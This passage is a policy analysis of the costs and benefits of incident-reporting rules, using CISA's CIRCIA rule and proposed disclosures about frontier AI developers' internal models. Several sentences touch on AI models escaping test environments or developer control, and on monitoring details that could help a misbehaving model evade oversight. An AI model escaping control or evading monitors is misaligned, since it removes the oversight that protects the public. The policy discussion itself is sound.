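The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) considered this method for a rule on reporting cyberattacks. A 2022 law, CIRCIA, requires the agency to make operators of critical infrastructure report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The proposed rule, CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), would cover about 316,000 organisations.

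CISA estimated that its incident reporting rule would cost $2.6 billion over 11 years, or $244.6 million a year after discounting, with a range of $225.4 million to $415.4 million. Industry would pay $1.4 billion of the total and the government $1.2 billion. Completing the reports accounts for only $79 million, at about three hours for each incident. The largest cost is reading the rule, at $1.06 billion, which includes $432 million for nearly 13 million organisations to find out it doesn't apply to them. AI laws with a compute threshold avoid almost all of this cost, because few companies need to check whether they have used 10^26 operations.

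CISA described the rule's benefits only in words. White House guidance recommends break-even analysis in such cases, and CISA's parent department had used it for rules against terrorism. CISA didn't finish the calculation in its notice, but it suggested comparing the cost with a loss of $52 million per incident. Dividing the annual cost of $244.6 million by $52 million gives 4.7, so the rule would have to prevent about five such incidents a year to break even. Preventing five sounds easy when compared with the nearly 16,000 incident reports CISA expected each year.

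The choice of $52 million largely determines that result. It is the 95th percentile of known losses from 1,893 incidents between 2012 and 2021, and fewer than ten of them a year cost more. A typical incident cost about $266,000, and at that figure the rule would have to prevent 920 a year. CISA preferred the higher figure because companies would report only substantial incidents. But it expected most of the covered organisations to be small businesses, few of which could lose $52 million. On the other hand, the largest loss in the data was $12 billion, and preventing one like it would pay for the rule for 49 years.

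CISA quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls this kind of argument a conditional justification. It sets out what would have to be true for a rule to be worth its cost, so that people can check those assumptions as evidence arrives. It doesn't show that the assumptions are true. CISA asked the public for better figures on the number of incidents, their cost and the effect of early warnings.

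There is some evidence that organisations act on CISA's warnings. The agency cites research by the security firm Bitsight, which found that organisations were about 4.7 times as likely to fix a software flaw quickly if CISA had issued an alert about it. Sustained attention on social media was associated with a 2.7-fold increase. The true effect of the alerts is probably smaller, because CISA may choose to publicise flaws that organisations would have hurried to fix anyway.

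The Congressional Research Service's *CIRCIA* compares the rule's cost with estimated US cybercrime losses of more than $450 billion in 2024. Preventing about 0.05% of those losses each year would cover the cost, but many of the losses fall on people and businesses the rule would do little to protect.

The rule is not yet in force. CISA missed a legal deadline of October 2025 and sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that it was still pending on 10 November. Many comments on the proposal had asked for a narrower scope and less work.

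### What information is worth to later policy

Reports may also help legislators choose better rules later. Economists call this benefit the value of information, which depends on how often the information would change a decision.

Suppose a safeguard would cost developers $200 million a year. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year if a suspected hazard is real, and nothing otherwise. Legislators think there is a 30% chance that the hazard is real, so the expected benefit of requiring the safeguard is $150 million a year. This is less than the cost, so they don't require it.

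If reports always showed whether the hazard was real, legislators would require the safeguard only when it was, for a gain of $300 million a year in those cases. With a 30% chance that the hazard is real, the expected value of the reports is $90 million a year. If reports give a clear answer only half the time, their expected value falls to $45 million a year. If legislators also ignore half of the clear answers, it falls to $22.5 million a year.

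Better information can also save companies money. If legislators think the chance of a real hazard is 60%, they will require the safeguard, and there is a 40% chance that developers will spend $200 million a year on something useless. Knowing the truth would be worth an expected $80 million a year, all of it from dropping the rule if the hazard isn't real. Companies that expect strict regulation therefore have some reason to want officials to have good evidence.

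If legislators delay the safeguard for a year to study reports, they give up $100 million in expected net benefit in the 60% case, and perfect information would take 15 months to make up for that loss. It would usually be better to require the safeguard at once and repeal it if the reports show that it is unnecessary, but this depends on repeal being easy, and often it isn't.

The policy value of a report can be much larger than the harm it prevents directly, but a report has no policy value if the political outcome is already settled. Its policy value also depends on what it contains. Legislators might learn which safeguards work from reports of how often models escaped their test environments and what stopped them, but not from a framework that restates general principles.

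### Pricing one requirement at a time

Break-even analysis is often more useful for a single feature of a law than for the whole law. CISA considered requiring companies to keep incident records for six months instead of two years, which would have saved about $18 million a year. The two-year requirement therefore breaks even if it prevents one $52 million incident about every three years. CISA kept the requirement, arguing that investigators often don't learn who was behind an attack until months later.

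Charnock and colleagues similarly compare possible disclosures about the models developers use internally, but don't put prices on them. They recommend starting with four disclosures that they think bring substantial benefits for little burden.

| Disclosure | What outsiders gain | What could go wrong | Among the four priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying behaviour the developer watches for, and its planned response | A view of how ready the developer is for an incident | It may reveal weak procedures | Yes |
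| How internal models' capabilities differ from public ones | Early warning of a jump, for example in hacking | Rivals may learn about unreleased models | Yes |
| Safeguards on internal models | Assurance, and a chance to suggest improvements | Details could help a thief or a misbehaving model | Yes |
| Share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | A sign of where errors or sabotage could enter later models | It may expose gaps in oversight | Yes |
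| Share of computing power that internal models use | A sign of how fast AI is taking over research | Rivals may speed up in response | No |
| Scores on tests of AI research skill | A measure of progress towards autonomous research | The tests are hard to run reliably, and the best models may soon reach the maximum score | No |

Reporting the share of changes that a human reviews looks like particularly good value. A developer could probably calculate this single number from its own records, and an official would learn a good deal if it fell from 90% to 20%. However, a developer could keep the number high by having staff approve changes they have barely read, so how staff review changes also matters.

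Charnock and colleagues did not analyse how much staff time their disclosures would take, so their ranking relies on their judgement of the burden. They expect most of the work to come at the start, when a developer has to list all its internal models. They expect later reports to take little work because they draw on existing documents.

### Public or confidential

Publication is worth its extra cost when outside readers can do something that officials can't or won't. Independent researchers can criticise a developer's general approach to training a model to behave well, and publishing that approach does little to help attackers. A description of the specific software that monitors the model for misbehaviour is more useful to someone trying to evade it. Charnock and colleagues would publish the general approach and give the details of the monitoring software to regulators or trusted evaluators.

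They also note that pressure to publish can discourage a developer from examining itself closely, because it might have to announce what it finds. In the earlier example, developers noticed half of their dangerous flaws. If publication lowered that share to 40%, reporting would prevent 2.4% of the harm instead of 3%, unless public readers acted often enough to make up the difference. Confidential reports mostly avoid this problem.

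For most subjects, requiring developers to publish a summary and give officials the details confidentially is probably the best value. The summary lets outsiders ask why a developer has no plan for a particular danger, and officials can check the developer's answer against the details.

### Quarterly or when something changes

A fixed schedule is easy to enforce because officials can see at once that a report is late, but it can be slow. If a developer gives a new model control of its training process ten days after filing a quarterly report, officials may not hear about it for another 80 days. A duty to report significant changes is faster, but it relies on the developer to recognise and admit that a change was significant.

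Charnock and colleagues propose reporting after every significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They also cite a proposal to base a report's length on how much has changed, so that a developer with nothing new could mostly reaffirm its last report.

Requiring a full report only after a significant change, along with brief reaffirmations, could take less staff time than requiring four full reports a year. If a full report takes 100 hours and a reaffirmation takes five, a year with two significant changes and four reaffirmations takes 220 hours instead of 400. If significant changes happened every week, the total would exceed 5,000 hours, and staff would be tempted to rush. Legislators would need to define a significant change fairly narrowly, perhaps as one that undermines the developer's earlier argument that its models are safe.

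### Self-reported or verified

Checking reports costs much more than writing them. The Future Society estimates that an outside evaluation of a large model costs €410,000, which comes to about €15 million a year for 36 models. Reducing the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by less than 0.02 percentage points would be enough to cover that cost.

Whether verification is the best use of the money depends on which step is weakest. In the earlier example, checks that raised the share of accurate reports from 60% to 90% would raise the share of harm prevented from 3% to 4.5%. Hiring enough officials to act on 60% of accurate reports instead of 20% would raise that share to 9%, and would probably cost less. CISA's plans reflect this, as about 45% of the rule's total cost is government spending, much of it on analysing reports and sending out warnings. California, by contrast, requested two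 positions for the office that receives AI reports.

This comparison somewhat understates the value of verification, because auditors may also find flaws that the developer missed, and officials are more likely to act on a report they trust. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't easily confirm a report's claims about internal models, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since a false statement leaves a written record. That record deters a developer only if the developer expects someone to discover the truth. The best approach may be to verify a few important facts and a random sample of the rest, so developers can't be sure which statements an auditor will check.

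### One filing or several

Critical-infrastructure companies already face more than three dozen federal requirements to report cyber incidents. Their representatives complained about overlapping reports at a public meeting in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Health, Auto Sectors Call for Limits on Cyber Reporting Rule* (2026). CISA's proposal would excuse a company from reporting if it has already sent substantially similar information to another federal agency that has an agreement to share it with CISA. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into aligning the final rule with existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

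*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York share developers' confidential safety reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Narayan worries that developers often run their most advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public ones, so the risks can appear before the public knows that a model exists.

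Sharing the reports with other states would add little to developers' costs and could increase the benefit, since a state with no reporting law could still act on a warning. It could also make other states less likely to demand their own forms. The main drawback is the risk of leaks. If ten state offices each store a copy and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is nearly 10%. Letting officials read the reports on one system without downloading them would reduce that risk. Other states would also need to ensure that their public records laws didn't require them to release the reports.

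The proposal is untested because New York's reporting law doesn't take effect until January 2027. It looks worthwhile for incident warnings, which many states might use, but less obviously so for detailed descriptions of security, which very few officials need to see.

### Whether audits, standards or liability would buy more safety

Critics can accept that reporting breaks even and still object that the money would do more good elsewhere. A minimum security standard, for example, protects model weights directly, without depending on anyone to read a report. Suppose a standard costs developers $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.4 percentage points, while a reporting scheme costs $50 million a year and cuts that chance by 0.05 points. The standard would reduce the risk twice as much per dollar and bring a net benefit of $200 million a year, while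 the reporting scheme would only break even.

That comparison depends on reporting being expensive. If reporting achieved the same 0.05 points for $3.2 million, a dollar spent on reporting would buy nearly eight times as much safety as a dollar spent on the standard. The standard would still prevent more harm in total, so a government that could afford both should adopt both.

The critics' stronger argument, made by Ben-Shahar and Schneider, is that disclosure displaces better regulation. If a reporting law makes legislators ten percentage points less likely to adopt the standard, it has a hidden cost of $20 million a year, about six times what the cheap version costs in paperwork and state oversight. Reports could also make legislators more likely to act by revealing poor security, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

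Audits and liability partly depend on reporting. An auditor needs a specific claim to check, and an injured person who sues needs records of what the developer knew. Liability costs companies little until something goes wrong, but it deters poorly when the damage would exceed what the company owns. This is a weakness of the audit-or-liability menu described earlier. Audits don't have this weakness, but someone must have the power to order changes when an auditor finds a problem.

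Defenders of reporting reply that governments don't yet know enough to write good standards, and that a bad one could waste hundreds of millions of dollars a year. This argument is more persuasive for the risk that a model might escape its developer's control, because nobody has a settled method for judging that risk and evidence from reports would be very valuable. It is less persuasive for the security of model weights, because specialists largely agree on the basic measures, such as multifactor login and outside security reviews. Legislators would learn little about these measures from several more years of reports and could require them now.
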